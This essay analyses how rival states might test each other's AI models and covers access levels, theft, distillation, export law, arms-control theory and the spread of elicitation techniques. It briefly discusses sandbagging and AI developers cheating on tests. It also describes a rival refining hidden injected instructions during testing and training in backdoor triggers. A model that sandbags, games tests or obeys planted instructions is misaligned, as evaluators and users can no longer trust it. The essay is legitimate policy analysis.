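The Code says that an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most evaluation methods. It doesn't say exactly which ones, so Charnock and colleagues presume it means risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and to their chains of thought, for monitoring after a model is on the market. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access for full assessments before release. That reading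 is sensible, but a company could dispute it.

The Code is vague about how deep access must be. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and following one of the first two may not be enough to comply. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their levels 1, 2 and 3, but concede that the text leaves room for disagreement. Companies may provide extra tools, such as custom fine-tuning, to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and undetected sandbagging. They must share training data and past test results where appropriate, which again depends on what "appropriate" means.

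A definition based on current practice also gives companies an incentive to limit testers' access. If most companies offer only queries, then query access counts as best practice, and a company that offers more puts pressure on the rest to do the same.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a separate standard for outside evaluations, more usefully recommends that testers be able to fine-tune a model wherever its users can. A host state can always fine-tune its own model, so by that logic a rival's inspector should always be able to as well.

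### Has a government tester held the weights?

The best evidence that no developer has given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model comes from Charnock and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that such access had not yet been piloted. They relied on public information and warned that companies may have given more access than they disclosed. Four months later, NIST described its more than 40 evaluations and reported nothing that contradicts this.

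Classified testing is the most likely exception. To test a model on a government network with no outside connection, someone has to put a copy on that network, so the weights would sit on machines controlled by the government or a contractor. But "classified environment" can also mean cleared staff in a secure room with a connection to the company's servers. Even a copy on a government machine could be sealed so that testers could query it but not open or retrain it. Having the weights in that form would add little to what testers could find out.

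Companies have sometimes let outsiders use their own data to fine-tune closed models. Charnock and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI in 2023. But there is no public record of a government tester retraining a closed frontier model with whatever data and methods the tester chose. American testers have more freedom with some Chinese models than with American ones, because Chinese companies publish weights that CAISI can download.

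Friendly governments can therefore use the first three of the four set-ups in the imaginary hacking test. An inspector who wanted to use the fourth, which added fine-tuning, on a rival's closed model would need access that no ally is publicly known to have received.

### Access can stop at the border

Even friendly testing arrangements depend on the government of the country where the model was built. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to reports collected in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

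The administration reversed the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company had confirmed the original request, and neither immediately commented on the reversal. If the reports are right, a government interrupted testing that companies had willingly arranged with a tester from one of its closest allies, and it needed no treaty clause or new law. Testing between rivals would therefore require more than a company's consent. The host state would have to make a binding commitment to allow the tests, and honor it in the weeks before an important launch, when it would have the most reason to delay them.

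## Why would a state keep its models from a rival's testers?

A state that has broken no agreement may still refuse to let a rival test its models. It may fear that the inspector will steal the model, find out what it can do, learn how to fool it, or train a competitor on its answers. Its export laws may also forbid the test. The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give the inspector a copy of the weights, but a poor reason to refuse queries. The risk of exposing the model's weaknesses is harder to avoid, because it remains even if the weights never leave the host's building. The legal objection is the weakest, because the governments that would sign the agreement also write the laws.

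### Theft

An inspector who copies a model's weights takes home the whole capability, which an arms inspector can't do by looking at a missile. The host still has its own copy, so it might not notice the theft. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief needs advanced chips to run the model, but any state that is a serious rival in AI already has some.

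If a model's weights are stolen, the host state can't recall, correct or switch off the copy, and the thief can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. The leading American developers already see danger in other people holding a model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful models with published weights. Their view is not disinterested, because they also stand to gain commercially from greater scrutiny of such models.

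The risk of theft is a nearly decisive reason not to hand over a copy of a closed model. It is only a weak reason to refuse black-box testing, because a tester can't copy a trillion weights by querying the model. The risk also shrinks as a model ages, so a host might agree to hand over a model it is about to replace, though this would be of little use to an inspector worried about the newest model.

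### Revealing the host's strengths

The records of a thorough hacking test show an inspector whether the model is over the agreed limit, but also which kinds of network it can enter, how long it takes and which software flaws it uses. The rival state could strengthen its defences against those methods or copy them. It could also learn where the host is ahead and redirect its own research.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive security information, which could leak to the other side. The tests themselves can contain secrets, because grading a model's answers about a weapon requires knowing what a correct answer looks like.

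Companies guard test findings even from the public in their own country. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

States sometimes want a rival to know how strong they are, because this can deter an attack. But demonstrating a hacking tool may help the rival block it. The host therefore has a good reason to limit what the inspector sees, though not necessarily to refuse the test. Telling the inspector only that a model is "under the limit" reveals far less than sharing a full transcript.

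A single model may be able to write malicious code, plan supply routes and translate intercepted messages. The host has agreed to let the inspector learn only about the forbidden capability, but an inspector with free use of the model can test the others too.

### Revealing the host's weaknesses

Worst-case testing also shows which inputs make a model misbehave. CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent, but a rival state's inspector could find similar flaws and report none of them, or report only the minor ones to seem helpful and save the most serious for a crisis. The host would have no way to tell whether the inspector had reported everything it found.

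This matters most if the host's government or army uses the model, or a close relative of it. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise captured documents. A rival that had tested the model could plant a document containing hidden instructions that it had refined during testing until they worked reliably. White-box access would make the instructions easier to refine, because the tester can calculate which changes to an input make a chosen answer more likely. The host could submit a civilian version and hold back the military one, but then the military version would go untested.

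Bucknall and colleagues also warn that cooperation could let one side plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in infrastructure the two build together. An inspector allowed to fine-tune the model could similarly try to train it to respond to a secret trigger. The host can deal with that by deleting the altered copy after the test, but the inspectors will still remember what they learned.

This is probably the hardest objection to resolve. Protecting the weights doesn't resolve it, because the inspector learns about the flaws from legitimate testing. The host could restrict the number and kind of queries, but every restriction also makes the test less likely to find a hidden capability.

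### Training a competitor on the answers

An inspector who never sees a model's weights can still use its answers to train another model. In this process, called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student can acquire some of the teacher's ability, though not its weights, at far less cost than developing that ability from scratch. Each answer gives the student more to learn from if it includes the teacher's chain of thought or the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible words.

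American companies say that Chinese competitors copy their models through distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", meaning distillation attempts that break their terms of service. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft. The companies also worried that imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

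Breaching a company's terms of service is much less serious than stealing its weights. A developer accused of distillation can say that it paid for the answers and was only comparing products, and the record of its queries may not show whether that is true. In a similar dispute, Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's engineers of using its coding tool while preparing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had been doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work.

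The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had systematically compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and dangerous subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude to develop competing products, but a safety evaluator might run the same comparisons.

Distillation (training one model on another's answers) is a weak reason to refuse a test of a model already on sale, because a rival can probably buy its answers under another name. It is a better reason to refuse a test of an unreleased model, or of a version with safeguards removed. An inspector would use such a version to collect worked solutions to dangerous problems, which a rival would want as training data and could not easily buy. But a test of fifty hacking attempts yields only fifty transcripts, and copying a model's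 broad ability usually takes far more. The host could also require that the records stay on its premises.

### Export law

Export law can block a test that both the company and the testers want. American export rules cover know-how as well as goods, so explaining controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who work with researchers in a rival country may have to consult the US Commerce Control List and check their partners against sanctions lists.

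In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models. In May, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. China also requires licences to export certain technologies, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI to its list, including algorithms that recommend content to users. China's rules treat providing technical services as a form of export, as well as selling a technology.

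Officials can also delay a model through negotiation. In June 2026, a co-founder of Anthropic held repeated talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials about the company's newest models, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In early July, it was still uncertain when allied countries would get the models.

A company or a university has to obey these rules, but two governments that had agreed on mutual testing could grant the licences or change the rules, as Washington did with its own rule on weights within four months. A government that says its law forbids an inspection doesn't yet want the inspection enough to do either.

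### Why inspections can defeat themselves

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), offers a general explanation for such refusals. A state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect, but the inspection may reveal too much. Arming is expensive, and two states could in principle avoid the expense by negotiating the same balance of power. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat, which Coe and Vaynman think is incomplete because inspections could show that neither is cheating.

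Their model has a monitoring state and an arming state. In each round, the arming state decides whether to admit monitors, and then whether to invest secretly in a forbidden weapon. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes public at once. If the attempt fails, monitors detect it with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what the arming state would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. Let *S* be the value that a deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of an arms race or a war. If payoffs in the next round count as much as payoffs now, the arming state will keep the deal only if

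[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the most the cheater could lose when the deal collapses. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

In an invented example, let *λ* be 0.2, *G* 20, *S* 5 and *k* 1. The expected profit from cheating is then 3, and the expected loss is 1 + 4*τ*. The deal holds only if *τ* is at least 0.5, so the monitors must be able to catch at least half of the failed attempts in each round. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites alone can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, a deal requires the arming state to admit inspectors.

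Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat and however little the two sides trusted each other. At worst, perfect monitoring would let the monitoring state respond to cheating just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying.

In practice, inspections also reveal other things. Inspectors may include spies, and a visit to check for one weapon may show how best to attack the base. The more the arming state opens up, the more the monitoring state could gain by exploiting what it has learned. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would rather do that than keep the deal, and it can't convincingly promise not to. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on safe openness the security requirement. If the limit is lower than the minimum openness needed to deter cheating,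 no level of inspection can both deter cheating and keep the arming state safe.

In AI testing, *τ* corresponds roughly to *d*, the chance that a test would find a dangerous capability if the model had it. Suppose again that black-box testing finds 20% of violations, testing with fine-tuning finds 90%, and a deal requires at least 50%. If the host can safely allow only enough access to find 40%, there is no deal, because any test strong enough for a deal would reveal too much. If the host can safely allow enough access to find 70%, the two sides might agree on a limited kind of fine-tuning, such as a few named tasks on the host's own machines.

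How badly the two requirements conflict depends partly on which other secrets are "colocated" with the capability being limited, meaning that an inspector would come across them while checking it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. The first requires inspections of a few large plants. The second is much harder to monitor safely because it could require visits to many military bases, to look for small, quick work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

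AI models compare badly even with the second ban because they are easy to copy and move, have many civilian uses, and may hold permitted and forbidden capabilities in the same file. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't look like anything civilian.

### When states have faced this choice

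Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the case most relevant to a host that refuses a test. It suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, according to Coe and Vaynman, because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had little direct evidence that the weapons programmes continued, but Iraq had hidden such work before, so analysts didn't find the lack of evidence reassuring. The inspections never settled whether the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

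Inspectors should therefore be slow to treat a refusal as an admission of cheating. It doesn't prove innocence either, because an honest state and a cheating one could give the same reasons for refusing.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have verified broad limits on arms, because they might have revealed weaknesses in its forces. France wanted the inspections to make sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of large warships, which the parties could check through espionage.

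The superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, but they accepted inspections in the rare cases where the conflict between transparency and security seemed mild. The Cold War arms races, together with those between the world wars and over Iraq, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That is a good reason to take the theory seriously, though it doesn't show that the conflict between transparency and security caused every failed negotiation. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a Perry World House article, argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of verification matter.

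### Where AI models fit the theory loosely

The theory describes a host's dilemma well, but several of its assumptions suit missiles better than models.

In the basic version, only one state can arm, whereas in AI each side would probably be both host and inspector. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

A bigger difference is that forbidden weapons only cost money in the model, while a more capable AI system may earn a great deal of it. If the secret project in the invented example makes a profit of 1 instead of costing 1, the expected gain from cheating rises from 3 to 5, and the monitors could deter cheating only by catching every failed attempt. A deal would also create less value, because it would save the two sides less. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to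 limit a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits.

Successful cheating may not become public either. A new class of warship is hard to hide for long, but the owner of a model that is very good at breaking into networks has strong reason to use it quietly. Monitoring would then have to catch successes as well as failed attempts.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitors never get false positives, but an inspector's own fine-tuning could produce one. In their model, dangerous information flows only from the arming state to the monitor, but an inspector who brings good elicitation methods may also teach the host something.

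Perhaps the most important difference is that engineers can partly control what a test of a model reveals, while a visitor to a military base can't help seeing the base. Even physical inspections can be set up to reveal less. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let each other photograph their territory from the air. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the country being photographed could first check that the aircraft carried only sensors of an agreed resolution, or could supply its own aircraft. If similar restrictions on a model test hid the host's other secrets without hiding violations, they would raise the safe maximum and make a deal possible where none had been. They would do little about weaknesses that inspectors discover during the permitted tests.

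### What happened when two rival companies tried it

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but in the summer of 2025 they tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface. Anthropic tested four of the models then available in ChatGPT. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company's published account mentions access to weights or fine-tuning.

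In tests of whether a model invents facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more mistakes. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks less well than those two. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic raised concerns about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which was OpenAI's newest model by the time the results came out that August.

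In all of these tests, OpenAI was studying what the models tended to do rather than the worst they could do, and it warned that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons unfair. For one test, its testers had found conversations that led particular models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did very well, but OpenAI noted that other models might have weaknesses that the test didn't look for. A rival trying to exploit Claude would have searched for such weaknesses.

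The exercise came out in the same month as the dispute over OpenAI's use of Claude. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access but said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It was evidently willing to let its rival test Claude, as long as the testing didn't help build a competing product.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a more formal arrangement, a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for flaws and dangers. The Information first reported the talks that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

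OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI stopped for unknown reasons, according to a third-hand account by Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests some possible reasons. A tester could distil the model or map its weak points. A company may also face enormous liability if it releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger. A state has a similar worry, since an inspector's report could be used to accuse it of breaking the agreement.

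The terms discussed are more informative than the guesses about why the talks failed. Two companies in the same country, with courts to enforce a contract, were willing to discuss only slightly more access than a paying customer has. Rival states would have no such courts and much more to lose. They might also have much more to gain, because an agreement could spare them an arms race, while the companies would mainly have gained an outside evaluation of products they were already selling.

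## When does sharing a test method pass on capability?

Testing carries risks for the inspector as well as the host. An inspector who is good at drawing out a model's best performance has to use that skill in front of a rival, who may be able to copy it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of "think step by step", a phrase that researchers found made language models do much better on many tasks when added to the prompt. Testers adopted it because it brought out ability that a plain question missed. Developers adopted it too, and some now include it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. A rival who had learned the phrase by watching a test could have used it immediately to get better results from its own models.

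Unless a model is sandbagging, it performs about as well for a customer or an army as for a tester, given the same prompt and tools. A technique that raises its score on unfamiliar test problems will therefore usually help with similar problems outside the test. Techniques that raise the score only by exploiting quirks of the test are safe to share, but they are useless to an inspector who wants to know about real attacks.

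Elicitation can also restore an ability that someone has suppressed, in which case the host gains little. Greenblatt and colleagues used one demonstration to unlock a hidden ability that anyone with the password could already use. The host might learn to hide the ability better next time, but it wouldn't have a stronger model. Sharing a test method passes capability to the host only when the inspector can elicit more from the model than the host can.

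### What a technique can be worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the benefit of techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. Different techniques help with different tasks, so the researchers converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount *C* of computing reaches a certain score using a technique. If a model without the technique would need *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as using five times as much computing in training would have.

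In one case, developers trained a checker to judge every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 percentage points. A model trained with about 200 times as much computing scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing, the 8-point gain is equivalent to about eight times as much training (200^(8/20)). Fine-tuning the checker used about 0.001% of the computing that went into the original model.

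Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
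| Teaching the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | No more |
| Using a trained checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have chosen flattering benchmarks. They think their figure for step-by-step reasoning is too high, because the large model in the comparison had too little training for its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as something that can change with the amount of computing, so a multiplier measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one. The techniques are also old, and current products already include several of them. The finding that the techniques cost little is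 more durable. A state that couldn't afford to train a model five times as large could easily afford any technique in the table, if somebody showed it how to use it.

Newer measurements suggest that techniques still matter, though less than the headline scores imply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared leading models on software engineering problems with and without the best scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and organise its work. In late 2024 the scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference later shrank, and the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark was running out of hard problems.

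In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds, which they call harnesses, for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model had to answer questions about what people in short stories believe or want. With the best harness, its average accuracy rose from 49% to 91% without any change to its weights. This is evidence that sharing ordinary code can pass on capability. However, much of the improvement came from code that did the reasoning in the model's place and handled each benchmark's questions differently. On one benchmark, the best harnesses contained rules that gave the answers, so a rival who copied one would mainly gain a way to answer that benchmark's questions.

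*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that, on average, 54% of the gain from automatically improved harnesses came from overfitting to the tasks used to develop them. Another 14% came from using more computing on each attempt. A harness that works on new tasks is more valuable, and a rival might make the benefit permanent by training a model to do the same work without the harness. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained this way performed worse than their harnessed teachers when they were the same size, but larger ones could narrow or close the gap.

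### The layers of a test protocol

Sharing the test method can mean sharing anything from a single sentence to a large set of training data. The hypothetical hacking test has five layers, and a rival would get something different from each.

| Layer | In the hacking test | What a rival could reuse | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Find out whether the model can copy a file from a locked server | Almost nothing | Which dangers worry the inspector |
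| Tasks and scoring | The mock network, and a program that checks whether the file has arrived | A practice ground for its own models | Which attacks the inspector understands, and perhaps how well its own models do |
| Prompts and tools | The instructions, command line, scanning software and file for notes | All of it, immediately, with any suitable model | How the inspector builds its own hacking agents |
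| Fine-tuning data | The solved hacking exercises | All of it, for this model and later ones | What the inspector's specialists know |
| Training recipe | The order of the training stages, the rewards and the settings | The method, possibly for quite different skills | How the inspector trains its own models |

Even the stated aim of a test can hint at how capable a developer's models are. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that when a developer reveals it has begun testing for a particular danger, others may conclude that its models are getting close to posing it. Some testing advice is useful only to someone with a very capable model, so offering it suggests that the adviser has one.

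A host can also collect material that nobody meant to share. Outside evaluators usually work through an interface that the model's owner runs, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, and they have to trust the owner not to record their questions. Because of this concern, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set.

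Fine-tuning data is probably the most valuable item in the table for a rival that already has good engineers. The low costs in Davidson and colleagues' survey cover computing but leave out human labour. The checker that judged mathematical solutions step by step needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than a thousand hours to produce even at five seconds each. A rival that copied the labels would avoid that work. If the fine-tuning takes place on the host's machines, the rival might not even need to copy them, because the improved weights are already there when the test ends. In the invented example, the host still has the much better hacking model after the test, and the inspector has only the host's promise to delete it.

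A training recipe is harder to learn by watching, because an observer can see which data went in without knowing why the engineers chose it. But the recipe may be useful far beyond the test. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes how one team raised the average score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of the original training unchanged.

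### A good test is also a training target

A rival that sees only a test's tasks and scoring doesn't learn any elicitation technique, but it can still use them to build the dangerous skill. Developers find it much easier to improve something they can measure. Reinforcement learning, in particular, needs problems whose answers a computer can score, and a well-designed hacking test is a collection of such problems. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges of this kind.

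An experiment in Davidson and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how much the scoring alone can improve a model. When a small model was trained on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles, its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5%. When a program first checked the solutions so that the small model could learn from verified ones, its score rose to 38.2%, more than twice the improvement without checking.

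How much a rival gains depends on how rare the test is. Practice hacking exercises are easy to find, so one more set would make little difference. A reliable test of how much a model helps with a biological weapon is much rarer, and writing one takes knowledge that governments try to keep secret. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its general results but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. A state with an experienced weapons programme could write its own tests, though, and sharing one would mostly save it time, because a test measures success without providing the ability to achieve it.

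Knowing the test also makes it easier to cheat. Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised the official American emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls properly only then. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note that an AI developer would hardly need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place. The risk of cheating is a reason for the inspector to keep the tasks private even when the host would learn nothing about hacking from them.

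However, keeping a test method secret can make the test less effective. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. A rival state would be less eager to help, but some tests fail for simple technical reasons that the model's owner could have fixed quickly.

### What rivals might safely discuss

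Writing about cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Bucknall and colleagues rate shared protocols as one of the safer areas. They argue that a protocol usually records what all the parties already know, so agreeing on one gives nobody a new capability as long as it avoids detailed national security practice. They also see little risk in sharing general testing software such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute publishes. They are much more cautious about elicitation techniques, because a rival could apply them directly to its own systems.

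Guest and Williams decide what can be shared partly by subject. They were choosing topics for track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens of rival countries, and wanted to avoid spreading dangerous capabilities or revealing how capable each side's systems were. They would let participants discuss how much access testers should have, how to make audits independent, and the technical details of testing for evasive capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto a server its developer doesn't control. They would exclude the technical details of testing for offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, because testers often have to improve a model's performance at the skill they are measuring.

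The distinction is sensible, since a state has little use for a weapon it can't control, but it doesn't always hold. Guest and Williams acknowledge that METR's methods for testing whether a model can replicate itself might help anyone build a better agent, including one for hacking.

Both analyses rest on judgement rather than experiments, and they leave out much of what an agreement on dangerous capabilities would need. An inspector can't learn whether a model can attack a power grid from a test of whether it can escape from its developer. Guest and Williams suggest that a state might prefer its rival to be bad at measuring its own offensive capabilities, since the rival would then find it harder to plan with them. Under an agreement, that preference would backfire, because a host that can't measure what its model can do can't reliably keep it within the agreed limit.

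Rivals have shared sensitive safety technology when both stood to benefit. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. A state might similarly be able to share a way to detect that a model is slipping out of its developer's control without passing on much capability, but sharing a way to make the model better at breaking into networks would pass that capability on.

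### Does know-how stay secret for long?

Guarding elicitation techniques makes little sense if the rival will soon have them anyway, and many do spread quickly. Davidson and colleagues compiled their whole survey from published papers, and open software lets anyone run elaborate test set-ups. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that closed models led open ones by four to eight months, which suggests indirectly that the methods behind closed models don't stay exclusive for long.

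AI models now spread published techniques. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect described giving AI agents without internet access the well-known challenge of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They closed part of the gap using techniques similar to those in the literature, without inventing a fundamentally new method.

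But a judgment based on published techniques leaves out those that are still secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne observe that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its paper but withheld such details for GPT-4, citing competition. The company has also closely guarded how o1 and o3 use extra computation to improve their answers.

A good training method can also be hard to rediscover. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Leading AI agents tried to match a recent human invention that was new to them, a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so knowing that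 a technique exists is evidently not enough to make it work. A rival state would also have human researchers and would surely get further than the agents.

The rapid spread of methods is a good reason to worry less about sharing prompts and general-purpose tools. It is a much weaker reason to relax about specialist data and training recipes, especially in biology and hacking, where the people with the best methods have the least reason to publish them. Even if a method would stay secret for only six more months, sharing it now could matter a good deal if the rival uses those months to break into networks.

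### The safest methods may not be enough

Rivals can most safely share the methods they both already have, but a test that uses only those may underestimate the model's worst-case capability by a wide margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that shared methods would find a dangerous capability 40% of the time if the model had it, and that adding the inspector's private methods would raise this to 80%. If the inspector initially puts the chance that the model has the capability at 50%, a test that finds nothing lowers the estimate to 37.5% with the shared methods alone and to about 17% with both sets. But using the private methods risks teaching the rival how to get more out of its model.

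An inspector can sometimes leave out a private method without weakening the test. If the host lacks the technique, the host can't use it to do harm today, so a test of the host's present abilities doesn't need it. But the inspector may not know whether the host has the technique, and asking would reveal it. The host's own private techniques are a bigger problem, because they add to what the host can get the model to do and the host has no reason to disclose them. How much the test misses will depend on which side is better at elicitation.

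Some of the shortfall comes from small token budgets rather than secret methods. The UK AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Two rivals could agree on a generous budget and reveal only that they were willing to pay for it. They could also add techniques to the shared list as these became public, though they would then test new models with somewhat old methods.

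Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer to allow for improvements that nobody has invented yet. Developers would take precautions before a model reached the level they considered dangerous. A treaty could similarly set its limit lower to allow for the methods each side keeps secret. The two sides would have to agree on the size of the buffer without comparing those methods, and a large buffer would also restrict models that pose no danger. A host with a model just above the lowered limit could object that the model was not dangerous, and the inspector could answer fully only by demonstrating the techniques it wanted to protect.

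## What if one side has better models or better testers?

A treaty that gives two states identical rights to test each other's models can still affect them very differently. One state may have more capable models, and either that state or the other may have testers who can get more out of any model. If one side has better models, the two sides have secrets of unequal value to protect. If one side is better at elicitation, they can test the same model and get different scores. Researchers have measured the gap between models many times, but there seems to be no public measurement of the gap between testers.

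### How far ahead are the leading models?

Most public estimates compare open models with closed ones. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also roughly shows the gap between the two countries. Researchers usually express this gap in months. A model is six months behind if it performs about as well as the best closed model did six months earlier.

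Epoch AI found that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap may be a little wider in hacking, which matters more for an agreement on dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

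The measured gap between models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models, which would worry an inspector most. Developers have working models well before they release them, and a government may have a secret military model. Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed, so the gap between open and closed models is an imperfect proxy for the gap between China and America. Benchmark scores also depend partly on the tester's skill, so an unknown part of any measured lead in models reflects elicitation.

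A model that is a few months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, another Chinese open model, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

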